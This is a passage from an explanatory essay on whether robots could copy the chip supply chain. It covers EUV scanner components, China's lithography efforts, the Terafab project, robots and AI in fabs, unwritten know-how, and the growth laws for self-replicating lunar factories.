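An EUV scanner makes its light from tin. A small furnace melts the metal, and a nozzle releases it as a stream of droplets, each about a third as wide as a human hair. About 50,000 times a second, one laser pulse flattens a droplet and a stronger one turns it into plasma at 200,000°C, which emits light at 13.5 nanometres. The laser, made by the German company Trumpf, is a carbon dioxide laser, like those used to cut sheet steel. Several amplifiers in a row raise its power to more than 20 kilowatts, which produced about 250 watts of usable EUV light in the scanners of the late 2010s.

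Air and glass absorb this light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors instead of lenses. A single polished surface reflects almost no EUV light that strikes it head-on. Zeiss, the German optics company that supplies ASML, therefore coats each mirror with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. The small reflections from successive layers reinforce one another if each pair is about half a wavelength thick:

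13.5 nm / 2 ≈ 7 nm.

Each mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, so about 2 per cent remains after 11 reflections, including the one from the mask (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02). At most 5 watts from a 250-watt source reaches the wafer, which is why the laser has to be so powerful.

The mirrors must also be extremely smooth. Zeiss says that if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre. Reuters reports that the mirrors take months to produce. Technicians grind and polish glass that hardly expands when it warms up, then repeatedly measure the surface and remove the remaining errors with a beam of ions.

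The last major part is a pair of moving tables, called stages, that carry the mask and the wafer. Electromagnets hold them up and drive them back and forth in step. Sensors track their positions to a fraction of a nanometre so that each new layer lines up with the one below. ASML buys many of the parts from suppliers, then assembles and tunes the machine.

The machines and materials needed to make these parts are mostly familiar. An ion-beam polisher consists of a vacuum chamber, pumps, a power supply, an ion source and a robotic arm or table. A coating machine has a similar chamber with blocks of molybdenum and silicon inside. Steelmakers use most of the world's molybdenum, and electronics factories use tin as solder. One level further down, almost everything needed comes from ordinary industry, including steel, welders and machine tools for the chambers, and magnets, copper wire and ceramics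 for the stages.

A few items have little or no use outside EUV lithography, including the droplet generator, the machines that inspect EUV masks with EUV light, and the instruments that measure the mirrors. Each of them could hold up the whole scanner. Zeiss can correct only the bumps it can detect, for example, so it needs an instrument more accurate than the mirror it is making. Building that instrument takes an excellent laser, a stable room, very good reference surfaces, and a long process of separating the mirror's errors from the instrument's.

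Some equipment serves more than one branch of the supply chain. An EUV mask is a mirror like those in the scanner, with about 40 pairs of the same two materials on the same sort of glass, plus a pattern of absorbing metal on top. An industry that can coat the scanner's mirrors therefore already has much of what it needs to make mask blanks. Overlaps like this lower r, the number of new kinds of part that each existing kind requires.

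Published part counts don't help to estimate r. An EUV scanner is commonly said to have 100,000 parts, but Trumpf counts 457,329 in the laser that drives it. Since the laser is part of the scanner, the two figures must be based on different definitions of a part, and neither gives the number of different kinds of parts.

### Chips inside the machines that make chips

Every machine in this branch contains chips. The stages need processors to correct their position thousands of times a second, the mirror-measuring instruments need image sensors, and the vacuum pumps need motor controllers. During the shortage of 2021 and 2022, toolmakers including Applied Materials said they couldn't get enough chips to finish their machines on time, which delayed the fabs that would have relieved the shortage.

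The need for chips to make chips is easier to meet because most of the chips in a scanner don't have to be as advanced as those it prints. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with the technology appeared in 2019, so its engineers developed EUV using chips made with older processes. A new industry could likewise begin with a fab that uses older processes.

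Computation may be a bigger obstacle. Light spreads as it passes through a scanner, so chipmakers must distort the pattern on a mask to make it print correctly. Calculating these distortions for a leading-edge chip takes large data centres, and Nvidia now sells its AI processors for the job. Older chips could do the same calculations with more time and electricity.

### China's attempt

China has come closest to testing how much of the chain one country can copy. It has the world's largest manufacturing industry, so it should be able to supply the ordinary parts of most branches. It also has a strong reason to try, because foreign export controls keep it from buying the best equipment.

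China's toolmakers have done well with the machines that add and remove material. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports record orders for domestic etching, deposition, cleaning and electroplating equipment. But component shortages could delay deliveries. Building the final machine domestically doesn't guarantee a supply of the valves, sensors and power supplies inside it.

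Lithography is much further behind. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China had begun making its own immersion scanners by July. These machines shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 193 nanometres through water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. Chipmakers elsewhere have relied on them since the 2000s. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, against 130 from ASML. By the NASA team's tests for closure, China can now make the right kind of machine but far too few of them.

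Reuters has described a secret effort to build an EUV scanner in Shenzhen. China began a drive to recruit chip experts from abroad in 2019, and former ASML engineers helped complete a prototype in early 2025. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor because attempts to match the size of ASML's machine had failed. By December 2025 it was generating EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wanted it to make them by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

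The Chinese prototype relied heavily on foreign parts. The team salvaged some from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries, and used restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates disassembled and reassembled scanner parts while cameras filmed their desks. Optics was the main weakness, because the team struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. This fits the scanner's parts list fairly well, since the mirrors depend on some of the most specialised equipment in this branch of the supply chain.

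A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate EUV light source in October 2026. The company says 90 per cent of the source is domestic, but the remaining tenth could contain the hardest parts, as with older claims of 90 or 96 per cent closure. The figure also covers only the light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that mass production is still three to five years away, with power and long-term stability as the main problems. Tom's Hardware gives about 250 watts for the source in ASML's early production scanners. The Langdao source produces 15 watts, so the same exposure would take about 17 times as long.

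The forecasts for China concern different milestones, which is why they seem to conflict. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. The people who spoke to Reuters were forecasting when a prototype would produce working chips. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. China can learn from a finished product, but a slow or unreliable scanner that prints a few good chips could still be years away from useful production.

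Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that the announcements may be partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies to relax their controls. He had not yet heard of any mass production with a DUV machine that China announced several years ago. His caution seems reasonable. However, Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters there was "no doubt" that Chinese EUV was technically feasible and that only the timing was uncertain.

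China may also be able to avoid EUV for longer than its rivals did. The narrowest line a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly

width = k × wavelength / NA,

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures the range of angles from which the optics collect light, and k depends on the process and can't fall below 0.25 for dense lines. With k at 0.3, an immersion scanner (NA 1.35) reaches about 43 nanometres and a standard EUV scanner (NA 0.33) about 12. Fabs can print finer patterns with DUV light by dividing a layer among several exposures, and about four would match one EUV exposure. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018. ("7-nanometre" is the name of a generation and doesn't describe any particular part of the chip.)

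In September 2026, Chinese researchers outlined a way to go beyond the 3-nanometre generation with DUV alone, according to DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026). Each extra exposure adds deposition and etching, where Chinese toolmakers are strong, but also another chance to misalign the pattern. The method would probably lower yield and require more machines per chip. It may still suit a country that cannot buy EUV scanners, and it would suit a robotic industry with cheap machines.

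China's experience is a better guide to how many parts are hard to make than to how long a robotic industry would need. Export controls slowed the work, while engineers who already knew how to solve the problems and access to old ASML machines sped it up. But after six years of effort by thousands of people, a handful of specialised components still kept the scanner from printing chips, even though China could make almost everything else.

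### Terafab

Terafab, which Tesla and SpaceX announced in March 2026, would bring together the stages of chip production that use the machines, whereas China is trying to make the machines themselves. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) describes a plant of 100 million square feet in Grimes County, Texas, more than five times the floor area of the world's largest building. The first phase should cost $16.8 billion. The companies want the plant to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, including chips for Tesla's humanoid robots.

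The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* describes this as bringing the production chain "under a single roof". The roof covers only the last few stages:

| Part of the chain | Source |
|---|---|
| Logic chips, memory, packaging and testing | Terafab |
| Masks | A smaller research fab in Austin plans to make its own |
| Manufacturing process | Licence for Intel's 14A, a process more advanced than any now in volume production |
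| Scanners | ASML |
| Etching, deposition and inspection machines | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA, according to reports of orders |
| Wafers, gases and chemicals | No announced plan to make them |

The orders were reported in HardverFokusz's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026), a short item on a Hungarian technology site, but ASML has confirmed it expects Terafab as a customer. ASML's finance chief says the company's expansion plans for 2027 and 2028 allow for the project, according to Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML* puts the first delivery in mid-2027 and suggests the scanner could then sit idle until the experimental building is ready.

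Terafab would depend heavily on those deliveries. Musk has spoken of eventually processing a million wafers a month. If each wafer had 20 EUV layers, the plant would need 20 million exposures a month. A scanner that prints 220 wafers an hour and runs 70 per cent of the time makes about 112,000 exposures a month, so the plant would need nearly 180 scanners. ASML shipped 48 in 2025. To grow much faster than ASML, Terafab would have to copy ASML and its suppliers too.

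Even the stages inside the building rely on outsiders. Jon Peddie Research says that Intel will license its process and help design the packaging but won't run the plant, which should open in 2028. According to HardverFokusz, TSMC has discussed helping to build and maintain the plant in return for some of the space. Musk denied any plan to hand the project over (Shilov, 2026, *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*).

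When SpaceX filed to go public in May, the filing described only a general framework with Tesla, and neither Tesla nor Intel was obliged to stay in the project (Electrek, 2026). SpaceX also expected to keep buying a "significant portion" of its computing hardware from other companies (The Star, *SpaceX targets in-house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply, costs*, 2026). The August announcement and the equipment orders make the plant more likely, but they don't add making machines to its plans.

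Terafab is therefore closer to Ford's River Rouge than to a self-replicating factory. It is less complete than River Rouge in one way, because River Rouge started from ore and coal, while nothing announced about Terafab suggests that it would make even its own wafers. Terafab could show that one company can run logic, memory and packaging together, but it would provide very little evidence about whether robots could reproduce the machines inside it.

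### What physics requires

Much of the supply chain exists because of prices and history. Until the 1980s, most chip companies designed, made, packaged and tested their own chips. These jobs were then split among separate companies because specialists could spread the cost of better equipment over many customers. A robotic industry under one owner could recombine them. It could also leave out most of the thousands of suppliers, since many make slightly different versions of the same thing, and one good pump design could replace a dozen.

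Some well-known dependencies can be avoided. Most of the very pure quartz in the crucibles for growing silicon crystals comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, but factories can make equally pure quartz artificially at a higher cost. The 12-inch mask is also optional. ASML (2026) reports that Intel has processed more than a million wafers on High NA scanners, years before the larger masks are due.

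Other items, such as the pellicle, a thin film that keeps dust off a mask, improve yield but aren't essential. Early EUV pellicles blocked 12 to 20 per cent of the light, and Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung preferred to work without them. Designers of a self-replicating industry could look for more items to leave out, accepting slower machines or fewer good chips.

Chipmaking needs pure silicon however the companies involved are organised, because stray atoms change how silicon conducts. Fine patterns need short wavelengths, repeated exposures or charged particles, and each layer has to align with the one below. EUV light needs a vacuum and layered mirrors because air and glass absorb it. But using EUV is partly an economic choice, since DUV with more exposures can make some of the same patterns, and an electron beam can draw finer lines, though very slowly. Physicists have also proposed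 making EUV light with particle accelerators, which would avoid the tin droplets used in current machines but still need the mirrors.

Copying the chain would be expensive even with these savings. The 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that giving each major region a self-sufficient chain would cost at least $1 trillion upfront and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 per cent. The association's members benefit from open trade, so they had some interest in a high estimate. The study assumed human labour and ordinary construction, and robots might greatly reduce the costs of both.

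How much would have to be copied depends mostly on what the self-replicating industry starts with. A large industrial economy already has the steelworks, chemical plants, machine tools and motor factories that most branches of the chip supply chain trace back to. It would have to add perhaps a few dozen specialised types of machine and a few hundred very pure materials, along with the instruments to check them. A 100-tonne seed factory on the Moon would have to add all of these and nearly all the industries that supply them.

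## What general-purpose robots can and cannot replace in chipmaking

People who argue that a robotic industry could make its own chips assume that general-purpose robots, which can switch between many physical tasks without being rebuilt, will take over the work humans now do in chipmaking. How much difference this would make depends on how much of the difficulty of chipmaking is labour.

### The work left in a modern fab

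Wafers already move through a modern fab without human help. Small vehicles on rails below the ceiling carry them in sealed boxes of up to 25, and software routes each box. TMTPost's *三星电子半导体部门设机器人团队，拟2028年开始实际部署*, a Chinese news item from November 2026, gives an industry estimate that fabs have automated 90 per cent of wafer processing and 80 per cent of packaging and testing. The item doesn't define these percentages, but they probably count production steps. Even a fab that has automated every step still has to maintain its machines.

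Maintenance accounts for much of the remaining labour. In an etching machine, for example, ionised gas slowly eats away the parts around the wafer and leaves a film on the chamber walls, which eventually flakes off and ruins chips. A technician has to shut the machine down, flush out the toxic gases, open the chamber, replace the worn parts and wipe the surfaces clean. The technician then fits new O-rings (rubber seals that keep air out), closes the chamber, pumps out the air and checks for leaks. Before going back into production, the machine runs test wafers until the particle count drops and the etching rate settles.

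The fiddliest parts of this job are the hardest for a robot. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, says robots still struggle with tasks such as fitting an O-ring or driving a screw. An O-ring is soft, and it can leak if it twists in its groove or traps a hair. Warner attributes the difficulty to robots' hands, most of which have fewer independent movements than the 23 he counts in a human hand.

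Other jobs depend more on judgement. If chips near the edges of some wafers start to fail, engineers look for a machine that handled the bad wafers and not the good ones. They then find out whether a worn ring, a drifting sensor or an impure gas caused the failures. Engineers also tune the recipe for each step. A recipe can have a dozen or more settings, and a change that improves the shape of a hole may spoil its depth.

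Installing a new machine can take more work than years of maintenance. A High NA scanner arrives in about 250 crates, and about 250 engineers take six months to assemble it. If they all worked on it full time, that would be about 125 person-years of labour.

### What labour costs

Fabs employ few people relative to their cost. TSMC's 2024 plan for three fabs in Arizona included $65 billion of investment and 6,000 permanent jobs, or about $11 million per job. Texas Instruments expected its $11 billion fab in Utah to create about 800 jobs, or about $14 million per job.

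If each worker cost $200,000 a year and each plant lasted ten years, the Arizona plant would cost $6.5 billion a year and its labour $1.2 billion. Labour would be 16 per cent of the combined cost in Arizona and 13 per cent in Utah. Including materials, electricity and spare parts would lower both shares.

Wages therefore explain little about where fabs are built. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2020 that an American fab cost about 30 per cent more over ten years than one in Taiwan or South Korea. They attributed 40 to 70 per cent of that gap to government incentives. The association was lobbying for American subsidies at the time, so it had a reason to stress incentives, but the rest of the gap still includes construction and utilities as well as wages.

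A shortage of skilled workers can delay a fab. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough people locally who knew how to install the equipment. It transferred the skills by bringing technicians over from Taiwan, and the fab later reached yields comparable to those of its Taiwanese plants.

### Hand work upstream

The $65 billion also pays for the large amount of labour needed to build the plant and its machines. Construction at the Arizona site employed around 12,000 workers in 2023, twice the permanent staff planned for all three fabs. ASML has about 44,000 employees, far more than any single fab, excluding workers at Zeiss, Trumpf and ASML's other suppliers.

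Much of the work in these companies is assembly by hand. Freitas and Merkle noted in 2004 that routing wires, mounting optics and fitting sensors remained largely manual even as other assembly lines became automatic. ASML makes scanners in small numbers, and each one needs all three kinds of work.

Special-purpose automation is a poor investment when few units are made. Suppose a wiring job takes a technician ten hours per scanner at $100 an hour. ASML shipped 48 EUV scanners in 2025, so the job would cost $48,000 a year. A machine that cost $2 million to develop and did only this job would take more than 40 years to pay for itself. A general-purpose robot could also mount sensors and do many other jobs, which would spread its cost.

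General-purpose robots could therefore matter more to toolmakers and builders than to fabs, which have already automated their most repetitive work. But the robots would have to learn each new job cheaply. According to Freitas and Merkle, engineers had to develop and debug most robotic assembly separately for each product. A robot that took months to train for every bracket would have the same problem as the $2 million machine.

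### Factories where robots build robots

Fujitsu Fanuc's plant, which the NASA team had found encouraging in 1980, opened in January 1981. Freitas and Merkle report that it cost $38 million and ran for one or two of its three daily shifts with nobody present. Fanuc expected 100 people to produce $70 million of robots and other equipment in the first year, and 200 people to produce $300 million a year after five years. The plant was an economic failure and eventually closed.

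Fanuc tried again in 1998 with a factory where a two-armed robot assembled smaller robots, using a vision system and six force sensors to correct for parts that were slightly out of place. Freitas and Merkle call the factory's robots effectively self-replicating, "given parts". That condition excludes most of the manufacturing, as did von Neumann's assumption of a lake stocked with parts.

UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, started production at a humanoid robot plant in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the line can finish a robot every ten minutes and can make more than 10,000 a year, which is consistent with running eight hours a day on about 208 days. UBTECH sold only 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, less than a fifth of what the plant could make in six months.

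UBTECH's own robots unstack pallets, load materials and carry them around the plant alongside human workers. *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026) reports that final assembly uses robotic arms, driverless carts, rotating workbenches and power-assisted manipulators. A power-assisted manipulator is usually a lifting aid that a worker steers by hand, which suggests that people still do much of the fitting. Neither article mentions motors or chips being made in the building.

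XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, launched its own line four days before UBTECH's, and the first of its IRON humanoids walked off it. The company says machines do more than 80 per cent of the core manufacturing processes (Xinhua, *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end*, 2026), though that share depends on what it counts as core. Mass production has since slipped to January 2027. *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the line should eventually finish a robot every two and a half minutes. The first robots will mostly greet customers and guide visitors rather than build other robots.

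Each IRON robot contains three of XPENG's Turing AI chips, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Robot Production Line Officially Activated* (2026). At full speed, the production line would use 72 of these chips an hour. XPENG has no fab, so a faster line would only increase the number of chips it needs from outside suppliers.

| Factory | What machines do | What people or suppliers provide | Distance from closure |
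|---|---|---|---|
| Fanuc, 1981 and 1998 | Run some shifts unattended; assemble robots in the 1998 plant | Supervision, repairs, many parts, all chips | Close for assembling small robots, far for making their parts |
| UBTECH, 2026 | Move materials; do some of the assembly | Part of the assembly, probably nearly all parts, all chips | Far for both assembly and parts |
| XPENG, 2026 | Over 80% of core processes, by its own count | Remaining assembly, probably most parts, all chips | Perhaps close for assembly, far for parts |

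RepRap prints about half its own parts but needs a person to assemble them, whereas these factories automate assembly but buy most of the parts. Even a line that assembled every robot without human help would make none of the robots' chips.

Robots can't yet do all of the assembly either. The German company Agile Robots uses robots to build robots in Munich, but people still make the robots' hands and do the final assembly (Koetsier, 2026, *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*). This fits Warner's remark about O-rings and screws. XPENG says each hand of its IRON robot has 21 independent movements, close to the 23 of a human hand, so the remaining difficulty may be more about touch and control than the number of joints.

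### Robots and AI inside fabs

Robots have made the most progress in fabs as inspectors. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries has used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, at its Vermont fab for more than four years. Spot walks among the pumps and gas equipment, reads gauges and measures temperatures. At the company's Singapore site, two Spots have patrolled the floor below the fab since April 2026. By November they had walked about 900 kilometres, made more than 90,000 inspections and completed 99 per cent of their missions successfully, according to inews24's *자동차 공장 밖으로 나온 아틀라스* (2026), a South Korean report. A person still has to replace any overheating pump that Spot finds.

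GlobalFoundries hopes to automate manual work next. It will start testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, in early 2027, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs* (2026). Lam Research has already put a maintenance robot into a customer's production fab. Lam's chief executive said the robot made machines perform more alike and kept them available for longer. But robots of this kind rely on human direction and don't replace staff, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

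Samsung has the most detailed plans. It has set up a robotics team for its fabs, and the team's first target will probably be routine maintenance, according to *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026). The company intends to choose partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots to work from 2028, according to *삼성 "반도체 공장 무인화"… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* in the South Korean newspaper ETNews (2026). It also plans to show its own manufacturing humanoid at the CES trade fair in January 2027 and has a 2030 target for "AI factories", according to *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027* (Kim, 2026).

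*Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) links Samsung's plan to a costly dispute over bonuses. If workers have that much leverage, the fabs must still depend heavily on them. Going from the first robots in 2028 to fabs without people in 2030 looks very optimistic.

Freitas and Merkle wrote in 2004 that chipmakers had dreamed of fabs without people for two decades, but that the cost of getting different systems to work together had stopped them. Adrien Plouffe, an engineer at GlobalFoundries, still calls this integration the biggest challenge for mobile robots. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* that the three rival memory makers are working on common charging standards for fab robots. That suggests they expect to use many robots, but charging is one of the easier things to standardise.

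AI may take over diagnosis sooner than robots take over repairs. Samsung has built a platform that shares production data with its equipment and parts suppliers in real time, according to TechNews's *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子* (2026), a Taiwanese report on coverage in South Korea's *Chosun Ilbo*. Samsung wants to extend the platform into an AI system that runs the factory. Sharing the data makes sense because it combines the chipmaker's knowledge of which wafers failed with the supplier's knowledge of how its machine works.

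A fab without people would need extremely reliable repairs. Suppose it has 1,000 machines and each breaks down once every 500 hours, which makes two breakdowns an hour on average. If robots fix 99 per cent of them, they still need help once every 50 hours. An engineer on call could easily handle that at a fab in Texas, but on the Moon, with no engineer available, unrepaired machines would accumulate.

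### Hands and precision

A workshop's precision comes from its instruments, reference surfaces and control systems, so better robotic hands would not make it more precise. A skilled technician can place a part by hand to within perhaps a tenth of a millimetre, while a lithography scanner aligns layers to within about a nanometre, which is 100,000 times finer. A robot would need the same equipment as the technician to reach that precision.

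In any one step, a machine can't hold tolerances finer than its tools and measurements allow, but toolmakers can improve on their tools over several steps, as they did with early lathes. A workshop can even make a flat plate without a flat reference, by grinding three plates against each other in pairs. Let a, b and c be the heights of the bulges in the three plates, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates fit only if the bulge in one fills the hollow in the other, so for every pair to fit,

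a + b = 0, b + c = 0, and a + c = 0.

The first two equations give a = c, and the third then makes all three zero. Every plate has to be flat, although none was at the start. (The workshop also has to rotate the plates between passes, because some twisted shapes can match.)

Measurement sets the limit here, as it does for Zeiss's mirrors. Averaging repeated readings reduces random error by the square root of their number, so 100 readings reduce 1 nanometre of noise to 0.1. A fixed error, such as that from a mirror that sags by the same amount every time, stays in the average however many readings the workshop takes.

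Robots would help by working through the night and taking thousands of repetitive readings, but they would still have to build each generation of instruments before starting on the next.

### What the manual leaves out

The other obstacle is knowledge that nobody has written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, a relative of the one that now drives EUV scanners. He found that no laboratory had succeeded using published papers alone, and that the successful ones had been in contact with people who had already built the laser. For instance, the length of one electrical lead mattered, and even the builders didn't always know this.

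Sometimes nobody has the missing knowledge. American nuclear weapons contain a classified material known as Fogbank, which the government stopped making around 1989. When engineers followed the old records to make it again in the 2000s, the result didn't work properly. They eventually discovered that the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the finished material needed, and that a modern cleaning step was removing it. The original workers hadn't recorded the impurity's role because they hadn't known about it.

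Intel's "Copy Exactly!" policy requires a new fab to reproduce a successful one as closely as possible, including details that seem unimportant, because its engineers can't always tell which ones affect yield. The policy suits chipmakers well because they have working fabs to copy. It would help much less on the Moon, where gravity, materials and much of the equipment would differ from the original.

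Simple chips depend less on this kind of knowledge. Zeloof made his in a garage with bought wafers and published methods. The problem is worst for leading-edge chips and EUV mirrors, where small details matter most and companies keep them secret.

### Could AI work it out?

More capable AI might recover the missing knowledge. Fogbank gives some support for this, because the engineers working on it rediscovered a crucial fact by experiment. An AI system could examine far more records than they could, and its knowledge would not be lost through retirement. Robots could also record every movement, force and temperature as they worked. Once one robot had learned to service a chamber, its owner could copy the skill to thousands of others, whereas TSMC had to fly its technicians to Arizona.

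*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment at Lam Research in which people and simple algorithms competed to find the right settings for a simulated etching step. Contestants paid an imaginary price for every test. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. The algorithms usually failed to beat this when they started from scratch, but when the engineer made the first rough adjustments and an algorithm took over, the cost fell by about half.

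Those algorithms began with no knowledge of how etching works. Today's AI models have learned a great deal of physics and chemistry and might well manage the early stage too. But the contest used a simulator, which produces results immediately and includes only the effects its programmers knew about, so a surprise like the Fogbank impurity couldn't occur.

Experiments on real wafers are slow because a leading-edge wafer takes about three months to go through a fab. If a fault shows up only in the finished chip, engineers get about four rounds of testing a year. They can shorten each round by running wafers through only the suspect steps, and they can test many ideas at once, but they can't test every combination of settings. A step with ten settings and three possible values for each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible recipes, which would cost about $59 million to try at $1,000 each. An AI that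 chose its experiments well would need far fewer tests, but it would still have to wait for the fab to process the wafers.

Recordings also have gaps, because a robot logs only what its sensors measure. Even an error-free record of Fogbank production would have missed the impurity unless someone had thought to test for it.

Samsung's maintenance robots could provide some of the first good evidence on whether robots can do technicians' manual work. A robot would have to service a whole chamber, including the O-rings, and return the machine to production as reliably as a technician does. The number of robots at work would be much weaker evidence, since they might all be carrying boxes. If a fab ran for a year with nobody inside, through all its unplanned breakdowns, that would nearly prove that robots can do the routine work.

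To test how much unwritten know-how matters, a chipmaker could give an AI system the manuals, machines and robots for a process it had never run, and forbid any contact with the engineers who run it. If the system reached normal yield about as fast as a team with expert help, unwritten knowledge would be a minor obstacle. If it stalled for years at a low yield, robots would need people to teach them, however dexterous they were. A robotic workshop could show that it can improve its own precision by building a measuring instrument more accurate than any it started with, and then using it to make a better mirror.

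## How small a complete system could be and how fast it could grow

Even if robots could do every job in the chip supply chain, copying the whole chain would be of little use if the result had to be as large as a continent's industry or if each copy took a century. The smallest size at which the system is complete therefore matters, as does its doubling time, the time it needs to double its productive capacity. Engineers and economists have studied doubling time much more than minimum size.

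### An unknown minimum

NASA's *Realization*, another part of the 1980 study's report, said that nobody yet knew the minimum size of a fully autonomous self-replicating system. There still seems to be no published estimate that includes chips. The 100-tonne and 12-tonne lunar seeds don't supply one, since neither design specifies a working chip factory.

The nearest substitute is a Boston Consulting Group study, which estimated that giving every major region a self-sufficient chip supply chain would cost about $1 trillion. MUFG's *The Staggering Cost of Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency* (2022) adds the study's estimate that these chains would cost up to $125 billion a year more to run than today's arrangement. The study sized them to meet all 2019 demand, while a minimal system could make far fewer chips. But a minimal system would also need its own steelworks, and the study placed its chains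 in economies that already had steelworks and power stations.

A large economy can also be incomplete. The United States has about $34 trillion of private equipment, buildings and public infrastructure, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of essays on how fast an automated economy could grow. It still buys its EUV scanners from the Netherlands. SEMI, a chip industry association, considers true independence "incredibly difficult for any single nation", and the first barrier it lists is that a few companies control key stages.

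Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* suggests why small designs are rare. A factory is normally much bigger and more complicated than its product, but a self-replicating factory has to make something as big and complicated as itself. Most published designs either start from complicated ready-made parts or start from raw materials and become unmanageable. The essay proposes starting between these extremes, with a machine that builds up material, a milling machine and a pair of remote-controlled arms, and then seeing how much of itself the set can make. That would be a useful experiment, although none of these machines makes chips.

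### Machines that come only whole

Some parts of a factory are easy to scale down. A workshop can install one lathe instead of fifty, and a chemical plant can use smaller tanks, though a small tank needs more steel and loses more heat per litre. A common engineering rule is that the cost of building a plant rises with its capacity to the power 0.6. By that rule, a plant with a tenth of the capacity costs about a quarter as much (0.1⁰·⁶ ≈ 0.25), or about two and a half times as much per unit of capacity.

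A scanner is different because it works only as a complete machine. One EUV scanner makes about 1.35 million exposures a year, enough for 90,000 wafers with 15 EUV layers each. The table gives rough figures for how fully a fab with one scanner would use some of the other large machines it depends on.

| Machine | What one can do in a year | Use by a one-scanner fab |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | 90,000 wafers | All year |
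| Furnace for growing silicon crystals | About 100,000 wafers | Most of the year |
| Large reactor for purified silicon | About 400 tonnes, or 1.5 million wafers | About three weeks |
| Electron-beam mask writer | About 600 masks | About five weeks for each chip design |

The silicon reactor could be much smaller, as the first ones were, though the silicon would cost more per kilogram. The mask writer would be harder to shrink, but an industry with only a few chip designs would rarely use it.

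Even one scanner would produce far more chips than a young industry needed. A wafer has room for about 60 logic chips the size of those in Nvidia's B200. If 40 of them work, 90,000 wafers a year are enough for 1.8 million B200s, at two chips per B200, provided other machines supply the memory. Binder uses a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that matching a human brain takes about a million billion operations a second, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. On that estimate, a B200 could run about two robots, and a year's output from one scanner could run about 4 million. UBTECH would need about 2,000 years to sell that many full-size humanoids at its early 2026 sales rate.

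The minimum size of a complete industry depends on the equipment it must contain, however little it makes, because it needs a whole scanner even if the scanner sits idle most of the week. Besides its 180-ton scanner, a small leading-edge fab would need perhaps a few hundred other machines, many weighing several tonnes. Together they would weigh well over a thousand tonnes, more than ten times as much as NASA's seed. This total excludes the building, the chemical plants, and the workshops that made the mirrors.

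Growth would make better use of those workshops. A scanner can last for decades, so an industry that stayed at one scanner would rarely need to polish another set of mirrors. If it doubled every year, it would need one more scanner in the first year, two in the second and four in the third.

The scanner may not have to be as large as it is today. Physicists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory have printed EUV test patterns with tools that use only two projection mirrors. These tools expose an area less than a millimetre across, and their light comes from a particle accelerator, which is much larger than a scanner. With a compact light source, an industry that could accept slow production might build up chips from many tiny exposures. Settling for chips with coarse features would lower the minimum size of the system much further, since machines as small as the Minimal Fab's can make them.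 Most of the bulk would then be in the plants that supplied the silicon, chemicals and precision parts.

### The growth laws of 1981

Freitas and Zachary gave two laws for how a lunar seed would multiply. In the first, each factory builds one copy of itself a year. After a year of setting up, one factory becomes two, then four, so reaching N factories takes

T = 1 + log₂ N years.

Each factory makes 100 tonnes a year, so the total annual output of N factories should be P = 100N tonnes. The paper gives P = 100 log₂ N, which is almost certainly an error, because it makes the output of a single working factory zero.

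In the second law, all the factories cooperate on the next copy. The first factory builds a copy in a year, the two together build another in six months, and the three build the next in four. Making N copies takes

T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N years.

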